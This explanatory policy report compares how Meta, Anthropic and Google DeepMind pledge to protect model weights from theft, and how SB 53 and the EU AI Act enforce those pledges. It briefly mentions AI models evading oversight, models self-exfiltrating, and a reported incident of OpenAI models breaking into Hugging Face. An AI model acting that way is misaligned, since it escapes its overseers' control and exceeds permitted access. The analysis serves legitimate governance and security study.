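| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4, against theft by states | Ambitious security research and full logging of AI development, among other measures | Roughly SL4, plus protection from insiders with the highest access |

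The thresholds in the two versions aren't identical. Anthropic had also never spelled out the details of ASL-4, so it gave up a goal rather than a working standard. Still, it had made a definite commitment to security that would stop state-level thieves from stealing models that greatly accelerated AI research, whereas it now commits to research on how to stop them. By April 2026 it had started two of these research projects, as part of a published roadmap whose targets are "not hard commitments".

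For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the company's chief executive, couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe. In 2025 it had left employees with far less access out of ASL-3's scope.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger when applied to halting development than to security. Protecting one company's weights better reduces the risk that they will be stolen, whatever its rivals do. The argument still has some merit for security, because RAND expects SL4 to slow research, and a thief who can steal an equally good model from a careless competitor doesn't need to attack Anthropic. But that supports lower security only once such a competitor exists, and the old footnote already allowed for that case.

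The change became important in practice on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based this statement on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Under Version 2.2, meeting a similar threshold, which also counted projected progress, would have required security against state-level theft, whereas Version 3.4 requires only the measures in Anthropic's own plan.

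### When Anthropic would pause

Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it at once, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, Anthropic promised to "delete model weights." It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Meta's 2025 framework contains neither promise.

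Version 3.4 has no such rule. Anthropic instead commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay as needed until it could strongly argue that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead.
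- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

Both conditions depend on facts about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. In the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless, the policy requires no delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it added a sentence to make clear that it was free to do so.

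Anthropic used that freedom in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Holding back a release keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it, but does much less to prevent theft, because the weights exist once Anthropic has trained the model.

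### Outside checks

The most detailed recent outside review of Anthropic's safety work covered risks from automated R&D rather than security. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That assessment is relevant to which protections Anthropic should have in place, but not to whether someone could steal its weights.

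Anthropic requires a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers would see almost the entire report, including the description of the company's security measures that every report must contain. It isn't clear whether November's announcement triggers this rule, since Anthropic said that its research as a whole had met the threshold, and the rule applies to individual models. Reviewers would also be judging only a description of the security, which can be tested only by people trying to break in.

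Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to that of employees. If their access extends to security, they could learn details that are not in any published report, such as how many people can request the weights and how low the bandwidth cap now is. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but that review excludes "substantive outcomes". Anthropic does not promise in either version of the policy to tell the public if someone steals a model.

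## Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, uses RAND's scale of security levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends levels for dangerous capabilities, so readers can look up roughly which attackers should be unable to steal a given model. Anthropic instead wrote its own list of attackers, which it later dropped from its policy.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), released the day after Meta's 2025 framework, paired the thresholds with security levels. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the levels would help identify where "the strongest efforts to curb exfiltration risk are needed". It revised the framework in September 2025 and again on 17 April 2026, when it published version 3.1 (Google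 DeepMind, 2026), the latest it lists.

### Setting a Critical Capability Level

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. To set one, Google DeepMind works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how this works for hacking. Staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. They divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to acting inside its systems. Experts then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. A model reaches the CCL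 if it helps with such attacks enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) doesn't define "severe" with a number. Version 2.0 set the hacking threshold at a cost reduction of "an order of magnitude or more" and suggested a doubling in the speed of AI progress as an example for the research threshold. Version 3.0 removed both figures. The company said it now looked more directly at the harm a model might add in the real world, instead of mainly at its capabilities. This brings its method closer to Meta's, but outsiders no longer have a figure to compare with test results.

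For misuse, Google DeepMind measures the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Rivals' models therefore don't affect the rating, as in Anthropic's tests for weapons. Google considers rivals' models only later, when it decides how much protection its own model needs.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomes the lower thresholds but criticizes Google for not explaining how significant harm differs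 from severe harm.

### Early-warning evaluations

Google needs time to strengthen its security before a model reaches a CCL, so it tests models with "early-warning evaluations" and sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL. The gap is meant to be wide enough that no model crosses the CCL before the next round of tests.

How wide the margin must be depends on how often Google tests its models. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test them after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It has since dropped that schedule and now promises a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version gets another assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk. Google can also skip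 the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

Release is late to check whether a model needs better protection from theft, because someone could have stolen the weights months earlier. Google DeepMind says it also assesses models during development "as appropriate", but it doesn't commit to doing so by any particular stage.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of extra safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, Google may instead raise the alert threshold. Raising it is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but Google alone decides whether it was too low.

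For AI research, Google can also use evidence about its own progress. It expects outsiders may try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. If a model were speeding up research, Google should notice the effect in its own laboratories.

In version 2.0, this threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, but since version 3.0 it has applied only to one that "has been used" in this way. This creates a security problem because, under a literal reading, Google recommends stronger protection for a model's weights only after the model has accelerated AI development. An alert threshold could prompt Google to act sooner, but the framework doesn't require it to.

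### The recommended levels

| Risk | Threshold | Recommended security level | Google DeepMind's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | 2+ | Theft could be highly damaging, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Hacking | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but defences could adapt, and tighter security would slow innovation |
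| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| AI research: acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | A thief could develop more powerful models sooner |
| AI research: automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4, across the whole industry | A thief could reach far greater capabilities in a short time |
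| CBRN weapons: tracked level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to risk significant harm | None given | Not stated |
| Stealth and situational awareness: tracked level | Might significantly undermine human control | None given | Google judges whether existing security is adequate |

The numbers refer to RAND's levels, but Google DeepMind adopts only the levels' "goals and principles", not RAND's lists of controls. A level therefore indicates which attackers the security should stop but does not commit Google to any particular control.

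Level 2+ is Google's own addition. Until April 2026, Google recommended level 2 for all three kinds of misuse, and RAND's SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google says this "may include" a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, mock attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour.

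These are roughly the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3. But Google mentions measures to "prevent unilateral access" (access by one person acting alone) only at level 3. Level 2+ is therefore meant to cover insiders but may not include one of the most direct defences against them.

Google also kept its old argument for the CBRN recommendation, that the people who would gain most from such a model are probably less able to steal it than the attackers in RAND's SL3 class. That argument supported choosing level 2. Adding protection against stronger attackers is an improvement, but the argument doesn't explain why Google did it.

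### Why AI research gets stronger protection

The difference depends mostly on who could use a stolen model. A model that helps novices make weapons is most useful to people who probably couldn't break into Google, whereas one that automates AI research is most useful to those with a great deal of computing power. States and large companies have that power, and they are also the most capable thieves. Google DeepMind notes in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that most of the threats it considers in AI research involve well-resourced actors.

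The thief could also use the stolen model to build a better one, and use that to build the next. Stealing an automated researcher could therefore eventually give someone any of the capabilities in the table, rather than only the one that a stolen hacking model provides. Google warns that this could be catastrophic if there were no effective defence against rapidly improving AI in a thief's hands. It expects defenders against hacking to use AI too, and society to adapt to manipulation.

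Google recommends only level 3 for a model that accelerates research without automating it. It expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's tools and working practices, which a thief wouldn't get by copying the weights. A model that could replace a whole research team would depend less on those tools and practices, so its weights alone would be worth more.

This reasoning is persuasive about AI research but weaker about misuse. Google accepts that a leak of a model with dangerous CBRN capabilities could be highly damaging, but in arguing for moderate security it considers only whether the eventual user could steal the weights. Like Anthropic's case for excluding the strongest states from ASL-3, this argument leaves out the chance that a thief will pass the weights on to a novice.

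For hacking risks, Google recommends a security level that isn't designed to stop well-resourced states, even though it acknowledges that they might want the model. Its argument depends on defenders adapting quickly enough, which they might do if they already have similar tools. But a state that stole a model secretly could use it against targets that didn't know they needed to prepare.

### What Google promises to do

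Google DeepMind uses the word "recommend" for its security levels. It describes each one as "the minimum appropriate level of security the field of frontier AI should apply", which is a statement about the industry rather than a promise by Google. The GovAI post says that Google "commits to a higher security standard" in version 3.1, which is stronger than Google DeepMind's wording.

The nearest thing to a commitment is in the rules for accepting risk. After a model reaches a CCL, Google "will" consider its risk acceptable for further development or deployment if the weights have the recommended level of security. But Google can also accept the risk if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate. It gives three examples of grounds for doing so:

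- The protections already in place are good enough.
- They match or exceed those applied to other models with similar capabilities or risks.
- The benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Because of these alternatives, Google could leave a model below the recommended level without breaking any rule in the framework, simply by concluding that the lower level was adequate. Version 3.0 was even looser because it introduced all the conditions for accepting risk with "for example", which Google removed in April 2026.

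Google is firmer about releasing models. It says it will release a model that has reached a CCL only after an internal body has found, on the basis of a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. But for misuse risks, that rule doesn't apply to further development or use inside the company, which leaves security as the only condition. On a strict reading, Google couldn't continue developing such a model if it judged the security inadequate.

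Google DeepMind doesn't say what it would do in that situation. In version 2.0, it said that its response to a model without sufficient safeguards "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold", which showed that it was considering a halt but didn't commit it to one. It removed that sentence in version 3.0 and hasn't restored it.

Google also sets no deadline for reaching a recommended level. It says it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold, because it can't always predict what future models will need. As with Meta's clause, that could be too late for the slowest measures, which at level 4 may include better isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security.

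Google also doesn't name who decides whether security is adequate. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" and says responsibilities are clearly defined, but doesn't publish the definitions. As the GovAI post points out, readers can't tell who may block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. If a model that has reached a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments, but it states no similar aim to inform the public.

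### When rivals leave their models unprotected

Google DeepMind argues that its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". Suppose two companies have models that can automate AI research. One spends heavily on level 4 security and accepts slower research, while the other stays at level 2. A state that wants such a model can steal the second company's, so the first company's precautions hardly make the world safer.

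A calculation shows when this argument is strong. If n companies have equally dangerous models and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that someone steals company i's model that year. The table uses invented figures, in which better security reduces a company's annual risk of theft from 20% to 2%.

| Companies with equal models | Nobody improves | One company improves | Every company improves |
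|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 37% | 6% |
| 10 | 89% | 87% | 18% |

One company's effort makes almost no difference if there are ten such companies, but it removes about a quarter of the risk if there are three, which is a meaningful reduction. If thieves who fail at one company move to the next, the benefit is smaller than the table shows, and Google's argument is stronger.

But the calculation also assumes, not always correctly, that the models are equally capable and that one theft is as bad as several. When a company is six months ahead, nobody can steal an equally capable model from a rival, so the company's security matters most while it is leading. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described Google's newest model as having state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. If no rival's model was as good, Google couldn't cite rivals' weak security as a reason to protect its own model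 less.

Several thefts can also be worse than one. If a state steals one model, it may keep it secret and use it cautiously. Protecting a second model would still prevent harm, because a criminal group that stole it might sell it to anyone.

Another objection is that if every company waits for the others to strengthen their security first, none of them will start. Google came close to this position in version 2.0, where it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". "The entire frontier AI field" is also a demanding condition, because a single careless developer is enough to keep it from being met.

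Google made its position firmer in version 3.0 by dropping the sentence about its own adoption, but it still allows itself to match the security of other models with similar capabilities. It doesn't say how many models it would compare against, or whether they could be its own. If two companies both protect a dangerous model badly, each could cite the other to justify not doing better. Google would also struggle to make a fair comparison, because its rivals keep most details of their security secret.

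Google is right that the world needs every leading developer to protect its models. That is a good reason to want the same requirements for everyone, but only a limited reason for one company to delay. The first company to reach level 4 would also show the others that it is possible and what it costs.

### The Gemini models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the alert threshold for hacking. Google concluded that neither model had reached the CCL itself.

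Gemini 3 Pro reached the same alert threshold in November 2025. Google DeepMind gave it hacking challenges designed for experienced professionals, allowed 75 attempts at each, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google again decided that the model was below the CCL. So many attempts make testers less likely to miss an ability, which strengthens this result.

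Its CBRN results are harder to interpret. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and Google at first couldn't rule out that it had also reached the CCL, but decided after further analysis that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro then did notably better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA, and about as well as earlier models on a test of virology troubleshooting. Yet Google found that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the alert threshold, because the company had redefined the CCL in the meantime.

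Google says that the new definition is better calibrated to real-world harm. It also had evidence for its rating, since experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and rarely gave enough detail to act on. Google kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution. Still, the episode shows that a more capable model can fall below a threshold that its predecessor crossed, and outsiders can't check whether the new threshold is in the right place.

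Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the whole process of AI research, the area with the highest recommended security. AI was automating some parts, but people remained involved. This suggests that Argon was below the threshold for level 3. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research, but the companies define their thresholds differently, so this doesn't show which is further ahead.

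Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it called its strongest model, about two weeks after Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index whose latest entry is from 5 November, includes a card for Argon but none for Carbon. The index doesn't show whether a model with stronger cyber skills has reached the CCL, which matters because earlier Gemini models had already reached the alert threshold for hacking.

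### Which RAND level Google meets

Google does not appear to have said which RAND level it meets. Its closest statement is a tentative one in its own framework, that its security "may commonly exceed the baseline levels recommended here". The recommended levels range from 2+ to 4, and a claim to exceed all of them would be extraordinary, so Google probably means the levels for misuse.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro has one paragraph on weight security, which lists access management, physical security, mock attacks, protection for staff devices, stronger infrastructure, rewards for people who report flaws, and threat detection. Several of these were also examples of level 2 measures in version 3.0 of its framework. The list is consistent with level 2, but a company at level 3 or 4 would have all these controls too, so it doesn't show which level Google has reached. The framework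 also didn't recommend a level for Gemini 3 Pro, because the model hadn't reached any CCL.

The Argon report's chapter on mitigations has sections on training, safeguards during use, account monitoring, control of AI agents and access for trusted users, but none on protecting the weights. Google says it tests its security infrastructure by having people try to break in, and improves it based on what they find. It hasn't published test results that would let an outsider work out the security level.

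## What the law adds to Meta's pledge

When Meta published its 2025 framework, the Center for AI Policy objected that nothing in the United States required the company to keep its safety promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The European Union's AI Act instead sets a security standard that a company can't lower by promising less.

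### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers that have begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Meta. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that these developers' frameworks must address, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company.

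The law sets no minimum for these practices, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak security. The developer may also redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that breaks its own rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Meta's revenue was about $164.5 billion in 2024, so it took in $1 million every three minutes or slightly more. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, and a court might find several in one case.

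The same penalty applies if a large developer materially misleads the public about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. If Meta announced that only a few people could copy a model when thousands could, the Attorney General could sue over the announcement even if Meta's framework allowed thousands to do so.

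### Which document Meta must follow

Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which covers how it protects model weights. Meta does not appear to have done the same, so it probably relies on its 2026 framework to comply. That framework never mentions SB 53, but it uses the law's 10²⁶ threshold as one test of whether a model is "frontier". Meta also plans to let employees report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that appears in the law.

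If this is the right document, Meta's clause on critical models is now legally binding in California, along with its exemption for feasibility and cost. It is less clear whether the framework describes Meta's security practices well enough to comply with SB 53. Meta mentions "a baseline of controls" without listing them. It could argue that the law requires only a description of its general approach, and that its Muse Spark report gives more detail. But the law requires the description to be in the framework, and Meta doesn't say there that it has redacted anything about weight security.

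Meta presumably had to follow the 2025 framework until April 2026, so its promise to limit access to "a small number of experts" was probably enforceable for about three months. Meta may have removed the limit that April for reasons unrelated to the law, but SB 53 gives every developer an incentive to make such changes, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

As a partial remedy, SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The law doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be, but Meta's change log lists changes without giving reasons for them.

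### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed went further than California's law. It required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out. This requirement would have let the state challenge poor security regardless of what a company had promised. New York later amended the act to follow California's approach more closely. The act still requires companies to report critical safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, according to The Paypers'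 *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with access to Meta's internal records could learn how many people can copy a model. But an auditor who measured Meta only against its own framework would still have to decide what the terms "heightened" (for access controls) and "commercially practicable" mean.

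### The European standard

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta put Muse Spark on the EU market in April 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

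Publishing the weights would not exempt such a model from Article 55. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, as The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* explains.

"Adequate" is also vague, but under the Act the European Commission and the courts decide what it means. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is much more detailed than the Act itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to secure their models.

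A company that signs the Code must first set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state attackers from outside the company. It then puts controls in place to meet the goal.

| Aim | Controls listed in the Code |
|---|---|
| Track every copy | A secure register of every device and location that stores weights, and alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
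| Protect stored weights and weights in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys held on a dedicated security chip |
| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory, and confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Restrict access | Explicit authorisation for each person and program, reviewed at least every six months; limits on output speed; fewer people with direct access |
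| Stop insiders and self-exfiltration | Background checks, staff training, and sandboxes that isolate models from other systems |
| Test the defences | Mock attacks, rewards for finding flaws, tests of staff integrity, and outside reviews where the company's own expertise is inadequate |

Meta's clause on critical models contains none of this detail, although the inventory of weights Meta described in its Muse Spark report resembles the Code's register. The Code also has no exemption for cost. A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same aim, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must also tell the AI Office which attackers it aims to stop, what controls it uses, and how far those controls match guidance such as RAND's report.

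The Code doesn't specify how many people may have direct access to a model's weights, and it lets companies introduce controls in stages as the model becomes more capable. It also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. For any other model, the company must protect the weights throughout the model's life, until it publishes or securely deletes them, whether or not it finds the model to be critical.

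The Code also lets a signatory continue development only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Meta's condition that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels" is worded similarly, but the Code, unlike Meta, requires the signatory to define what it will accept, in most cases using measurable levels of capability, and to add a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

### Meta's refusal to sign

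Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He has a point about the level of detail, since Article 55 doesn't mention registers or encryption keys. However, the Code lets companies substitute other controls for the ones it lists, which weakens his objection as it applies to weight security.

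Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 applies to Meta either way. Meta must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In guidelines published that July, the Commission suggested that companies that haven't signed compare their own measures with those in the Code, and warned that these companies might receive more requests for information.

The AI Office seems to use the Code as a benchmark for all providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". By refusing to sign, Meta avoided promising to use the Code's controls or equivalents, but it may still have to explain why its own controls are good enough.

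### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue is nearly $5 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler doesn't name the recipients. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

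Enforcement is still at an early stage, though. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's procedural rules for fines were still in draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the AI Act.

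California has moved faster, though against a different company, OpenAI. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents caused by the company's models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case shows that the state is willing to sue over what a company does before it releases a model, though it doesn't concern stolen weights.

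### If Meta protected a critical model poorly

In the earlier example, Meta rates a partly trained model critical because a thief could use it to make a biological weapon. Suppose two thousand employees can copy the weights, and nothing limits how fast data can leave the servers. Suppose also that Meta decides neither problem is "commercially practicable" to fix, because either fix would delay the model too much.

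California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could sue Meta for breaking its own framework. He could demand the access lists and budgets that outsiders never see, but he would have to persuade a court that better protection was practicable. He might have a stronger case under Meta's condition about validated safeguards, which has no exemption for cost, though Meta could argue that its safeguards were sufficient. If Meta had publicly claimed that its security was strong, Bonta could also sue over that claim.

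Even if Bonta won, SB 53 would allow only a financial penalty. It doesn't authorise him to make Meta improve its security, although he could use other California laws.

Meta's qualifier would not be a defence under EU law, because Article 55 contains no such exemption. The Commission could compare Meta's controls with those in the Code, and Meta would struggle to explain why two thousand people needed to be able to copy such a dangerous model. The Commission could also order Meta to improve its security, which would do more to prevent theft than taking the model off the European market.

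But the AI Act might not yet apply. It mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and Meta would still be training this one in-house. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts models used purely for internal purposes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could use that passage to claim authority over the model, but it might lose. The security duty would clearly apply once Meta offered the model in Europe, but by then the weights might have been exposed for months.

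Either authority would first have to discover the problem. SB 53 requires companies to report a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury, so Meta might not have to report that a foreign state had quietly copied the model. Large developers must also regularly send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't require these to describe weight security. European officials have already learned of one serious incident late. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*.

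Until the Illinois audits begin, the authorities would probably learn about weak security only from someone inside Meta. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee could tell investigators how many people have access to the weights.

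## How the three companies' pledges compare

Meta and Anthropic both rewrote their policies in 2026 and dropped promises they had made in 2025, so the comparison needs five documents. The Meta columns cover critical-risk models, and the Anthropic columns cover models that need ASL-3 security.

| | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) |
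|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and mitigations fail | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and mitigations fail | Anthropic can't show that the model is well below a threshold for weapons or AI research | Model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level |
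| Attackers named | None | None for critical models | Detailed list of who is covered and who isn't | None | Those matching a RAND level, plus insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at level 2+ |
| Controls named | Access for "a small number of experts" | "Heightened access controls" | Broad criteria, such as monitoring and access control | No list; existing ASL-3 protections must stay as strong | Examples only |
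| Outside standard | None | None | RAND's report, as guidance "where appropriate" | Roughly SL4, as advice to the industry on stronger models | The goals of RAND's levels, but not the controls |
| Deadline | None | Before Meta considers deployment | At once, or temporary measures that give the same assurance | Already in force | None |
| Verification | None promised | Security overview with each release; yearly internal review | Plans for audits; yearly outside check of procedures | Regular Risk Reports, some with outside review; yearly outside check of procedures | Internal review |
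| Escape clause | Feasibility and cost | Feasibility and cost, now for access too | A competitor's dangerous conduct | Stronger security is mostly advice to the industry | Google may "otherwise" judge security adequate |
| Rule on halting | Stop if mitigations fail | Continue only if risks are "within acceptable levels" | Delete the weights if temporary measures fail | Delay in two cases that depend on competitors | No explicit rule |

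No company has a firm entry in every row. Anthropic came closest with version 2.2, which it has since replaced.

Meta's deadline for security measures is new in its 2026 framework. Meta says it must put in place the measures that a model's rating requires before it can consider deployment. Meta counts use by its own staff as deployment, so the deadline comes well before a public launch, but it still doesn't cover the training period.

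To use its escape clause, Meta would have to argue that a defence cost too much, using figures that only Meta has, while Anthropic and Google could point to competitors. Outsiders can check part of that second argument, since they know which models competitors have released, but not how well competitors protect them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) objected that "all the developers" let a competitor's weak practices excuse their own. Meta's security clause doesn't mention competitors, but Meta might still argue that a defence no competitor pays for isn't commercially practicable.

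Meta is unusual in the industry in not saying which attackers its security is meant to stop. METR quotes what eleven companies said about weight security in their 2025 policies, and at least five of them named the attackers they meant to stop: Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, the Emirati company G42 and Magic, which builds coding models. Google did so through RAND's security levels. xAI described its security as sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor".

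### Three attackers and one model

Suppose Meta, Anthropic and Google each have an unreleased model that could guide someone with a science degree through making a biological weapon. All three companies' policies cover this danger. Suppose also that Meta has rated its model critical, Anthropic has applied ASL-3, and Google has found that its model reaches the company's weapons threshold, for which it recommends level 2+.

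The first attacker is a group of ten experienced hackers with several months and $1 million to spend. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop an operation of about this size. The hackers break in through a supplier and look for an account that can read the model's weights.

Anthropic explicitly covered such gangs in version 2.2, which required it to be "highly protected" against organised cybercrime, with access controls, monitoring and an analysis of how criminals might attack. A successful theft wouldn't prove that Anthropic had broken its promise, because "highly protected" allows for some failures, but the company would need to explain how it happened. In version 3.4 Anthropic doesn't mention criminals, but it must keep its defences as strong as the ones it built to stop them. Google's level 2+ also covers such gangs, but Google only recommends that level and may decide that weaker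 security is adequate.

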